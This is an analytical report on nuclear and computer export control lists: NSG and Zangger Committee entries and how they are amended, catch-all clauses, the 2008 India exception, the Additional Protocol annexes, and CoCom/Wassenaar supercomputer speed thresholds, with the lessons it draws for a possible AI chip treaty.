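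When deciding whether to add an item to the dual-use list, members consider whether it is "significant" for a weapons programme and "controllable", meaning roughly that export controls have a chance of keeping it from a buyer. Good steel screws would meet neither test. The group treats the dual-use list as definitive, whereas the trigger list gives illustrative examples. A firm therefore needs no licence under a dual-use entry for a machine that falls just outside it, however similar the machine is to a listed one.

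The machine-tool entry in the 2023 edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, for example, covers machines that cut metal, ceramics or composites and can follow a programmed curve by moving along at least two axes at once. Most of its limits concern positioning accuracy, which is how closely the machine reaches the position its program specifies. These limits are in micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre, and a smaller figure means a more accurate machine. A human hair is roughly 70 micrometres thick.

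| Type of machine | Listed if its positioning accuracy is better than | Also listed, whatever its accuracy, if |
|---|---|---|
| Turning (lathes) | 6 micrometres, for machines that can work on diameters above 35 mm | No alternative test |
| Milling | 6 micrometres | It has two or more rotary axes for contouring, or coordinates five or more axes at once |
| Grinding | 4 micrometres | It has two or more rotary axes for contouring, or coordinates five or more axes at once |

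The entry then exempts machines that there is no good reason to control, such as special-purpose machines that can make only gears or crankshafts, and very large milling machines whose accuracy on the long axis is worse than 30 micrometres.

Accuracy figures such as 6 micrometres are comparable only if everyone measures them in the same way, so the entry relies on the 1988 version of the international standard ISO 230/2 and adds its own conditions. The machine and the measuring equipment must be kept at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test, and the measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine. Instead of testing every unit, a manufacturer can measure five machines of a model and average the results for each axis. If the national authority accepts the average, it becomes the stated accuracy of the whole model.

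The entry applies if any linear axis is more accurate than the limit, so a model's most accurate axis determines whether it is listed. Suppose that five lathes of one model measure 5.8, 6.0, 6.1, 6.3 and 6.4 micrometres on that axis. Their average is 6.12, so the model stays off the list, even though one of the five lathes was inside the limit. Because 6.12 is close to the limit, the maker should have to confirm the figure every eighteen months. This rule applies to lathes and milling machines with a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better, and it gives officials some warning if a model improves over its production run.

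Other wording deals with sellers who might make a machine look worse than it is. A lathe shipped without its electronic controller still counts if, by the maker's own specifications, someone could fit one. Testers have to measure accuracy with all available corrections switched on. Second-hand machines count like new ones. For inverters, the list also covers software and encryption keys that raise the performance of a device that is below the limit, so a supplier cannot sell a restricted version and freely send the unlocking code later. (Anyone writing a speed limit for computer chips would have to think about the same trick.)

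### Why a dual-use listing leads to a licence decision

IAEA safeguards track nuclear material, so inspectors would have nothing to count in a factory that uses a lathe to make car parts. The agency could also hardly station inspectors in every workshop that owned a precise machine. The group's members therefore required licensing offices to examine sales of goods on the dual-use list.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's basic principle, a government should refuse a sale if the item is for use in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work outside safeguards, or if there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to either. Officials consider whether the buyer's country has joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, whether the buyer has a record of secret purchases, and whether the item suits the job the buyer describes. Before approving a sale, the government should have the user state what the item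 is for and where it will be, and give an assurance that neither the item nor any copy will go to a forbidden use. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the seller's government should also secure the right to approve any resale.

The guidelines can't guarantee how goods are used after delivery, because they rely on the honesty of whoever signs the statement of use and provide no inspectors to check it. The members did add a way to stop a refused buyer from trying another country, which Britain had attempted by telegram in 1978. When one government refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, and they should not approve the same transfer without consulting it first.

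### Catch-all clauses

Buyers can get around a list with exact limits by ordering something slightly below them. In 2004 the group therefore asked every member to adopt a catch-all clause, which controls unlisted items based on their end use. By then Khan had become a seller of centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as he admitted on Pakistani television in February 2004. A few months earlier, American and allied officials had found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group.

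The current clause applies to unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use "in connection with" a nuclear explosive activity. Officials rarely have proof of intent, and the words "may be" let them act without it. But the clause does not mention the other activity the guidelines address, nuclear fuel work outside safeguards. An order of ordinary pumps for a secret enrichment plant is covered if a government is willing to connect the plant with a bomb. Most governments would make that connection, though the text leaves them room to argue otherwise.

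Catch-all clauses depend on information more than lists do. A customs officer can check whether a lathe meets a listed threshold, but inspecting a crate of ordinary valves won't show where they will end up, so somebody has to know about the buyer. Exporters also dislike the uncertainty, since a sale that needed no licence last month may need one today. The group only "encourages" members to tell each other about catch-all refusals, which is weaker than the consultation rule for listed goods. Members' catch-all clauses also did not directly cover a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member. The UN Security Council tried to fill that gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have effective export controls.

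### The complaint that suppliers legislate for others

The group now has 48 participating governments, while the NPT has about 190 parties. Non-aligned and other developing countries have long objected that the sellers write the rules and the buyers have no say in them. These countries rely on Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. In their view, a country that gives up nuclear weapons and admits inspectors has met its obligations, but the suppliers add further conditions and may still refuse to sell it an enrichment plant.

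Treaty review conferences have repeated parts of this complaint in milder language. In 2000 all the parties asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and not "hamper the development of nuclear energy for peaceful uses". The chair's paper from the 2022 conference, which ended without agreement, included a call for states to remove "undue constraints" on nuclear trade that were inconsistent with the treaty.

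The group acknowledges in its own account of its history that outsiders accuse it of trying to "deprive States of the benefits of nuclear technology". It replies that Article III.2 puts the duty on "each State Party", so each exporter must judge its own sales, and the group takes no collective decisions on licences. It adds that most members are also importers who must give the same assurances as everyone else, and that the lists are public. It also maintains that few NPT parties have ever had a request for listed goods refused, since almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

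The last point would otherwise be the most persuasive, but outsiders cannot check it because members share their refusals in confidence. A count of refusals also misses buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. The suppliers' case is weakest for restraint on enrichment and reprocessing, because the NPT does not distinguish those plants from other peaceful uses. Their case is stronger for full-scope safeguards, which the NPT's parties endorsed at their 1995 conference, three years after the group adopted them. Article IV is also hard to read as obliging a particular company to sell a particular plant.

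Some countries outside the group have declared that they will follow its guidelines. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025), a brief from a Vienna research centre, states increasingly treat the guidelines as the global standard. But a declaration brings "no rights or privileges", so these countries have no vote on revisions. Members discussed inviting developing "customer" countries as early as 1975, and in 1991 Russia at first wanted India to take part. An AI treaty that let only the few countries making advanced chips write its lists would attract the same complaint, probably from more governments, because far more of them want computing than want enrichment plants.

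### The India exception of 2008

The group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Its 1992 rule barred members from selling India trigger-list items because India kept part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they wanted civil nuclear trade. Both American law and the group's guidelines stood in the way, and changing the guidelines required the consent of all 45 countries that were then members.

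The first attempt failed when members met in Vienna in August 2008 and agreed only to meet again, as RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust", according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). Two weeks later, on 6 September, the members approved a revised text. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accused the United States of putting "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the proposal.

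The exception waived the guidelines' requirement for full-scope safeguards for India only, and let members sell it trigger-list items for civilian plants under IAEA inspection. The list itself did not change. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept wider inspection of the civilian plants, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Members agreed to tell one another about their sales to India. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that the text did not mention what would happen if India tested again.

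WILPF argued that the decision violated the NPT. That is doubtful under Article III.2 alone, because the article requires safeguards on the material involved in a sale, and the exception kept them. Article I supports the claim better because it forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. If India could run its power stations on imported uranium, it could save more of its own for bombs. The decision also contradicted the 1995 conference's call for full-scope safeguards. India's *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the decision as the end of the "technology denial regime".

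The episode shows fairly clearly that politics shaped the conditions of supply, while the list determined which goods they applied to. Under the list, sellers to India must still insist on safeguards for each plant. A powerful member wanted India as a partner and got the further conditions reduced. Supporters could say that inspectors gained access to Indian reactors they would otherwise never have seen. But Pakistan and Israel, the other main buyers outside the treaty, got no such terms, and the group published no general criteria for qualifying.

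India has since asked to join the group, but the members remain divided, partly because India is still outside the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. As a member, India could block a similar exception for Pakistan under the consensus rule that France obtained in 1975.

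## How the nuclear lists are amended

The consensus rule applies to the lists as well as to membership. A single government can stop the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Zangger Committee from adding a pump or changing a figure in millimetres, but both bodies have amended their lists many times. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board included a similar list in a model legal agreement, with a procedure meant to make the list easy to change. By 2023 nobody had used that procedure.

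### From a proposal to national law

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group discuss proposed changes in the Consultative Group, a standing committee that meets between the yearly plenaries. It can ask a Technical Experts Group technical questions, such as whether an entry's figures are obsolete or whether a new technology needs its own entry. The experts can only make recommendations, and every member has to agree before the list changes. The chair then notifies the IAEA's Director General and asks the agency to publish the new text. According to the group's own account, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, the group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents and keeps the records.

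The group publishes its amendments in batches, as it did after its 2016, 2019 and 2022 plenaries. Batching spares exporters from relearning the list every year, but a change agreed early in the cycle may wait two years or more for publication.

The Zangger Committee has become quicker at announcing agreed changes. In 1990, 19 governments each sent the IAEA a letter dated 3 September, and the IAEA published the consolidated list in November. In 2007, the members agreed to streamline how they make decisions and notify the IAEA. For the latest change, the chair signed one letter for all 39 governments on 13 November 2025, and the IAEA circulated it eight days later.

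An exporter's legal duties change only when its own government amends national law, and the 2025 letter set no deadline for that. Britain amends its list by statutory instrument, which ministers make under powers from Parliament. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks entries from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list with a T and those from its dual-use list with an N. It has no letter for the Zangger Committee, so the committee's changes presumably reach British exporters through the group's list. The South African government copied the full March 2000 edition of the dual-use list into an official notice, which replaced one from October 1994. Copying a dated edition gives companies a fixed text, but later revisions have no effect until a minister issues another notice. Two supplier countries can therefore apply different editions at the same time.

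### The Zangger Committee's changes since 1978

In its 2026 working paper, the Zangger Committee records the changes to its trigger list. The early dates are publication dates, and members sometimes agreed on a change much earlier. They agreed on the first change in November 1977, 13 months before the agency published it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Added heavy water plants and a few items of enrichment equipment |
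| February 1984 | Added detail on gas centrifuges |
| August 1985 | Added detail on reprocessing plants |
| February 1990 | Named equipment for gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers |
| May 1992 | Added specific equipment for making heavy water |
| April 1994 | Greatly expanded the enrichment section with equipment for laser, chemical, plasma, electromagnetic and aerodynamic methods; changed the coolant pump entry |
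| May 1996 | Updated the sections on reactors, reactor materials, fuel fabrication and heavy water |
| March 2000 | Added a section on uranium conversion |
| 2007 | Streamlined the procedure, without changing any entry |
| February 2008 | Added valves for centrifuge plants and more detail on isotope separation |
| June 2014 | Issued an updated list that included the amendments made since 2000 |
| February 2017 | Clarified several entries, including neutron detectors and heavy water |
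| February 2020 | Clarified that graphite not meant for reactors is free of control; broadened two reprocessing entries |
| November 2025 | Clarified that the controls on deuterium and heavy water apply only to reactor use; added three methods of making heavy water |

The committee changed its list 13 times in 47 years, or about once every four years, not counting the procedural change of 2007 and a correction of minor errors in 2009. The longest gap, between 2000 and 2008, was nearly eight years. That pace may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which run for decades, but a list of AI accelerators revised that slowly would often describe chips that data centres were already replacing.

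Many of the changes tightened existing entries. In 1990 the entry for coolant pumps covered only pumps for liquid metal, which few reactors use. It now also covers pumps for water-cooled reactors and circulators for gas-cooled ones. The entry for zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, used to apply above 500 kilograms in any 12 months and now applies to anything above 10 kilograms. The upper limit on the diameter of centrifuge rotor tubes has risen from 400 to 650 millimetres, so a maker can no longer avoid the entry by making the tubes somewhat wider.

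### How long the centrifuge entries took

Outsiders can rarely tell how long a change took to negotiate, because the meetings are confidential. British archives make the gas centrifuge a partial exception.

Pakistan obtained the URENCO designs in 1974 and had working centrifuges by 1978. The committee's 1978 update added only a few items of enrichment equipment. Britain made a proposal on centrifuge components in 1981, and the detailed entries appeared in February 1984. According to the IAEA text of 1990, these entries took account of developments "during the preceding decade". They came nine or ten years after Pakistan obtained the designs and more than five years after it had used them successfully. The last two or three of those years followed the British proposal, so most of the delay came before anyone is known to have asked the committee to act.

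Ordinary inverters took longer to be listed. More than 16 years passed between the first British worries about them in 1976 and the dual-use list of January 1993.

During those years a manufacturer could often sell Pakistan useful parts without asking for a licence. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and by then Khan was also selling centrifuge technology to other countries. The late listing was not solely to blame, because Khan already had the designs and Pakistan could have made many of the listed parts itself from unlisted metal and machine tools, as Iraq later did. Still, listing the parts earlier would probably have made the programme slower and more expensive, which could have given other governments more time to respond.

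A detailed entry helps an honest exporter know which parts to check, but it also gives a would-be buyer a partial list of what a centrifuge needs, which may have made suppliers hesitate.

### Narrowing the controls on graphite and deuterium

The committee has also used amendments to release goods from control. The February 2020 amendment clarified the "decontrol" of nuclear-grade graphite not intended for reactors. The November 2025 amendment did the same for deuterium and heavy water, which the optical fibre, pharmaceutical and chipmaking industries use.

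In 1990, the deuterium entry already had the words "for use in a nuclear reactor", so the 2025 amendment mostly spelled out what the entry had long implied. The graphite entry had no such words in 1990, so it applied to any use above its 30-tonne allowance. The allowance is now 1 kilogram and the entry covers only reactor use, so the control is much stricter for a reactor builder and no longer applies to a furnace maker.

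Even a clarification can matter commercially. If one government reads an ambiguous entry cautiously and requires a licence, while another allows the same shipment without one, the first country's companies lose orders for no gain in security. Unnecessary applications also take up time that licensing officials could spend examining suspicious ones.

In the same 2025 revision, the committee relaxed its control on heavy water for non-reactor customers but extended its control on the plants that make it. The section on these plants had described two production processes, one using hydrogen sulphide and the other ammonia. The new text adds three processes that use a catalyst to exchange hydrogen isotopes, and an entry for the columns that hold the catalyst.

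### The review of 2010 to 2013

Amending one entry at a time can leave old entries unchanged for years because no member has complained about them. At its 2010 plenary in Christchurch, the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided to review both of its lists in full. Technical experts met regularly for three years, and the 2013 plenary in Prague completed the review with 54 agreed amendments. The group's account gives no breakdown of how many tightened controls and how many loosened them. The same plenary set up the Technical Experts Group to keep the lists complete and up to date. It meets only when the Consultative Group asks it to, so members can still avoid awkward subjects.

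The group and the Zangger Committee have to keep two trigger lists aligned, and each has at times been ahead of the other. The committee brought its list into line with the group's in 1977. By 1992 the committee had the more detailed list, and according to VERTIC, the group updated its own to match. Uranium conversion was on the group's list in the 1990s, but the committee did not add it until March 2000. One possible reason is that conversion plants often handle natural uranium, while Article III.2 refers to equipment for special fissionable material. If so, the delay came from the committee's narrower mandate, which had also caused the argument over heavy water plants.

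The 2007 procedures were meant to make alignment easier, and the dates since then suggest that the group usually amends its list first. The group finished its review in June 2013, and the committee issued a new list in June 2014. The group published changes after its 2016 and 2019 plenaries, and the committee followed in February 2017 and February 2020. The committee's November 2025 revision also falls in the year when the group's next three-yearly batch of changes would have been due. Having largely the same governments in both bodies probably also helps alignment.

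### The list in the Additional Protocol

A state can add an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement to give IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997, after Iraq had shown how much a state could hide. The model has two technical annexes. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and a state must declare the scale of these activities each year. Annex II lists equipment and reactor materials. Every three months, a non-nuclear-weapon state with a protocol reports each export of an Annex II item, including the quantity and where the buyer will use it. If the agency asks, an importing state with a protocol must confirm what it received.

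Annex II lists items whose export must be reported to the agency, but it does not restrict trade. If an item is missing from the list, the seller still needs whatever licence national law requires, but the agency gets no report. Analysts at the agency compare exporters' reports with importers' declarations to find discrepancies. They also use the reports to learn something about buyers that have no protocol of their own and so disclose much less.

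In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, Goodman and Stern (2023) trace Annex II to a voluntary reporting scheme that the agency's Board endorsed in February 1993. The agency's staff had proposed that states report exports using the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list "as amended from time to time", so the reporting list would have changed whenever the group changed its own. The Board accepted the list "for reasons of convenience only" and kept the power to approve amendments. It used that power in December 1994, eight months after the group's revision, and again in March 1996. The protocol's negotiators then copied the voluntary list into Annex II with little debate.

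The negotiators of the Model Additional Protocol expected its annexes to need frequent revision. In 1996 they disagreed about whether the IAEA's Board of Governors should be able to amend them alone or should also need the consent of the General Conference or of each state. Belgium proposed the compromise that became Article 16, which lets the Board amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts". Any IAEA member may send an expert to an open-ended group, even if it has no seat on the Board. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. It then applies automatically to all Additional Protocols, so no state has to ratify it (Mayhew 2023).

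According to Goodman and Stern, nobody had formally proposed an amendment to the annexes by 2023. A committee on strengthening safeguards, set up in 2005, had earlier considered a proposal to update them, meeting six times over two years. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, reports that the committee could not agree on a single recommendation and that many saw its work as political rather than technical.

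Annex II therefore still largely reproduces the trigger list of the mid-1990s. Mayhew's study identifies gaps that the supplier lists have since filled.

| Subject | Annex II, unchanged since 1997 | Zangger Committee list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very small reactors | Exempts those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year | Has no such exemption |
| Coolant equipment | Names pumps, and refers to an American standard that has since changed | Names pumps and gas circulators, and refers to a different section of the American code |
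| Reprocessing | Has no entry for neutron measurement systems that help control the process | Has an entry |
| Fuel fabrication | Describes the equipment in general terms | Names particular machines, such as those that weld end caps |
| Centrifuge plants | Has no entry for special valves | Has an entry, added in 2008 |
| Heavy water | Has no entry for complete systems that restore its purity | Has an entry |

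Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. A bomb needs very roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, which a reactor at the exemption's limit would take 80 years to make, and the owner would still have to declare the reactor to the agency. Mayhew is more persuasive in objecting that the exemption counts only plutonium, because a reactor running on thorium produces uranium-233, which could also be used in a weapon. The suppliers' list of 1990 had the same exemption, with a note that it did not cover any reactor built for sustained operation at significant power. If states read Annex II that way, the gap is limited to small experimental reactors.

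The reports matter more for equipment that suggests sensitive work. Neutron measurement systems for reprocessing are usually designed for a specific plant, so an order for one could show that a state is building or running one of these plants. The exporting government may know about the sale from its licensing office, but Annex II does not require it to tell the inspectors.

### Why an easy procedure went unused

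Article 16 is faster on paper than the suppliers' procedure. One Board decision could update every protocol in four months, while the supplier groups depend on dozens of governments to change their own laws. The suppliers need consensus, and the Board's working group would normally decide by consensus too, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

The suppliers have some practical advantages. They meet every year, can refer questions to a technical group, and work towards a publication date. They are mostly exporters who want their competitors to follow the same list. An Annex II amendment would place a legal reporting duty on every state with a protocol, including many that had no part in writing the suppliers' lists. Those states have more reason to be wary, and the Board showed in 1993 that it would not let the group amend the agency's list automatically.

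Delay has made the task harder, because a state proposing an update now would have to defend more than 25 years of accumulated changes at once. Goodman and Stern write that what was meant to be a simplified process now looks like "a significant hurdle". They suggest updating the old voluntary reporting list first, since it has its own amendment procedure and would commit only the states willing to use it. But few participating states still send reports under that scheme, so a revised list might have little immediate effect.

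The promise of easy amendment also affected the original bargain. Negotiators disagreed about whether Annex I should include the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of advanced nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the items everyone agreed on, and said states could amend the annex later to deal with the rest. Tritium was still missing 25 years later. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could easily make the same bargain over a disputed category of chips or tools, and the side that wanted it listed would rely on a later agreement that might never come.

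Putting a list in a treaty annex gives it legal force, but a simple amendment rule is not enough to keep it current, as Article 16 shows. The article sets no date for a review and requires nobody to propose one. An AI treaty would need to set a date and make someone responsible for proposing a review. The first review would have to come within a year or two for the list to describe the chips then on sale.

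## Listing computers by speed from CoCom to Wassenaar

Computers, unlike nuclear plants, went out of date within a few years even in the 1980s, so governments that listed them by speed had to keep raising the limit.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's military. CoCom had no founding treaty, but its members agreed on common lists, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally needed the consent of all the others. Nuclear suppliers would usually sell to a buyer that accepted inspectors, whereas CoCom mostly aimed to keep communist countries from getting listed items at all.

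*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that American controls covered nearly all computer exports to communist countries until the mid-1980s. Such broad controls became impractical because manufacturers around the world were selling personal computers by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department let companies freely export the first models, such as the IBM PC-XT.

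CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a Dutch town, began in 1996. It had 33 members, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. They included Russia, once CoCom's main target, but not China. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus, which has been hard to reach since 2022. Each government then decides its own licences, and no member can veto another's sale.

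As with the nuclear lists, an agreed change has no legal effect until governments put it into national law. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit for computers. A 1997 US law required the president to first send Congress a report justifying such changes, and he did not send it until February 2011. The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued the rule raising the limit, so American exporters waited more than a year for the change.

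### What the two measures counted

The first American list of supercomputers named particular machines. Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of about ten of the fastest, and added a new model if it could carry out more than 100 million floating-point operations a second. (Scientific work uses floating-point arithmetic to handle very large and very small numbers.) The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary. In June 1991 the governments replaced the list of names with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

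MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which CoCom had adopted a year earlier. CTP rates whole-number as well as floating-point arithmetic, and gives less credit for operations on shorter numbers. If a processor performs R million operations a second on numbers that are B bits long, its rating is

R × (1/3 + B/96)

so a 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. Further rules combine the ratings of several processors in one machine.

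Officials could calculate a computer's CTP rating from its specifications without running a program. CoCom's members wanted this because the result of a timed test also depends on the quality of the software. But a CTP rating gives little information about a computer's memory or how quickly its processors can exchange data. Goodman and colleagues cite NASA tests in which slightly over half of a set of standard programs were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations, regardless of processor speed.

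GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government experts and computer companies agreed MTOPS was outdated. It did not accurately rate new processor designs or account for computers that a buyer linked together. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2005 to replace it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted APP in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

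APP is simpler. It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the peak rate of each processor, in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

Suppose a computer has 256 ordinary processors, each running at 2 billion cycles a second and completing four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor has a peak of 0.008 trillion operations a second, so all 256 have a combined peak of 2.048 trillion. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.61 WT, which is below the American limit of 0.75 WT set in 2006. Vector processors with the same peak would give 1.84 WT, well over the limit. Adding 57 ordinary processors to the original machine would also put it over the limit.

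AI developers train and run models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. APP excludes arithmetic on such numbers, so it is a poor measure of an AI accelerator's speed, and the American chip rules use TPP instead.

### How fast the thresholds rose

The 1991 and 1994 limits in the table defined which computers counted as supercomputers, and selling those required special security conditions. The later limits determined when a company needed a licence to sell to a group of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

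| Date | American threshold | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | Sales to military users in the listed countries |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Sales to civilian users in the listed countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Sales to any user in the listed countries |
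| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Sales to any user in the listed countries |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Sales to any user in the listed countries |

The table leaves out some intermediate steps. For example, the limit was already 85,000 MTOPS when the president announced the rise to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

Between June 1991 and January 2002 the threshold rose by a factor of about 970, which is roughly 92 per cent a year, or a doubling every 13 months. The comparison is rough because the meaning of the limit changed in 1996, but starting from that year's civilian limit still gives a doubling every 15 months. At the 1991–2002 rate, a computer threshold left unchanged for four years, the Zangger Committee's usual interval, would have ended up more than 13 times too low by the government's own later standard.

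The rise has since slowed. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, which uses the same measure, set the limit at 70 WT by 2023. If the international limit is similar, it has doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

Manufacturers complained throughout the 1990s that the government was too slow. An employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton, during his visit in early 1993, to lift the limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them. A government committee proposed a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS that September, but the United States had to negotiate the figure with Japan and got 1,500. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead.

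### Conditions on the use of a supercomputer

Supercomputer sales could carry conditions of supply similar to those in nuclear trade, and officials called them safeguards. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, limits on who could use it, and audits of the records of what it had run. The conditions were stricter for countries that worried Washington more.

Officials found it much harder to check how a computer was used than where it was. American law required a visit after delivery for every machine above 2,000 MTOPS sold to the listed countries, but GAO reported in 1998 that these visits confirmed only that the computer was where it should be. Energy Department laboratory experts said an owner could easily conceal what a computer was running. Inspectors could have examined the machine's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive, and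 the officials who made the visits had no computer training. Commerce Department officials said they no longer reviewed computer logs, had never made short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. China refused all visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. An AI treaty that limited what buyers could do with imported chips would run into the same difficulty.

### The two-line test

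Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart tried to find a sounder basis for choosing the threshold by comparing two speeds that both change over time.

A speed threshold is useful only if it lies between two lines. The lower line is the speed of the fastest computer that determined buyers can get despite the controls. A threshold below it burdens honest sellers without stopping those buyers. The upper line is the speed of the slowest computer that can do the work a government fears, and a threshold above it lets that work go ahead. Once the lower line has passed the upper one, no threshold can prevent that work.

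Goodman and colleagues placed the lower line by looking at each type of computer's size, price and number sold, whether the maker sold it through dealers, and whether owners could upgrade it without help. A Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge with two processors cost $128,000 in 1994, and one with the full 18 cost $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small machine below the limit and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues assumed that governments lose control of such a model about two years after its launch, when a second-hand market has developed. They therefore put the line at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, and expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

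The upper line was harder to determine because engineers tend to use the best computer they can afford. So the Stanford team asked them for the least powerful computer that would have done the job. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior scientists thought a 0.8 MTOPS minicomputer would have been just enough. A limit of 150 MTOPS would have blocked the sale of the mainframe without preventing anyone from designing the aircraft.

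The two traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers, nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, were weak by this test. A country could design a first nuclear weapon with a machine well below 1,500 MTOPS, as the United States had done with mechanical calculators, and code-breakers could divide their work among many cheap computers. But a group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, including weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. This left a usable gap between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS in 1995. The Stanford team expected the lower line to pass the first group of tasks in 1997.

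The upper line is less certain than the lower one because it is based on American practice, and scientists with poor hardware may write more efficient programs. The speed needed for a given task also tends to fall as methods improve, so the upper line can fall while the lower one rises. But new and more demanding uses keep appearing. One planned sonar system for detecting submarines needed at least 120,000 MTOPS. The team recommended reviewing both lines at least once a year.

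### The dispute over what buyers could obtain

The government relied on the Stanford study when it relaxed the rules in January 1996. The new 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers fitted the test, but the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was well below the speed the study considered uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. One possible justification is that a seller who knows the customer is a weapons laboratory can still refuse the sale, even if the laboratory might find the machine elsewhere.

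Approved licences for these computers fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Companies now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially difficult in China. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million. In the same period, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers.

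GAO's auditors thought the Stanford study had not proved its case. It had not measured how many computers were leaking to forbidden buyers or worked out what it would cost to stop the leaks. Its estimate of how many units made a model too common to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. It had examined how the American armed forces used fast computers, but not what China or Russia could do with them.

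The two sides partly meant different things by "available". GAO asked whether a buyer could get an equivalent machine from a foreign supplier without restrictions, and found that above 2,000 MTOPS it generally could not. American companies dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had their own controls. Goodman and colleagues were concerned with American machines that passed through dealers and second-hand markets. Both could be right, since a country can have a near-monopoly on a product and still lose track of thousands of units. GAO's demand for evidence was still fair, and the agencies it asked had none that buyers had secretly upgraded exported computers beyond the limits.

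### Clusters of ordinary computers

A buyer could also avoid the limit by linking many unlisted computers in a network. Each machine in such a cluster works on part of a problem, so the buyer doesn't need to import a supercomputer.

In 1995, clusters worked well mainly for tasks that divide into independent pieces. In code-breaking, for example, each computer can try its share of the possible keys without knowing what the others have found. Weather forecasting is harder to divide because the air in each region affects its neighbours, so the computers must constantly exchange results. The networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse at this than the connections inside a supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues reported that few of the programs they looked at gained much speed beyond about a dozen workstations. They therefore based the lower line on single machines, but warned that clusters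 needed much closer study.

Five years later, in December 2000, GAO reported that builders had used readily available parts to make clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new American threshold of 28,000. It called the controls "ineffective". One cluster was at a research centre in India, a country to which the limit was meant to apply. By then, the lower line had passed both levels that worried the Stanford team, at least for work that a cluster could handle.

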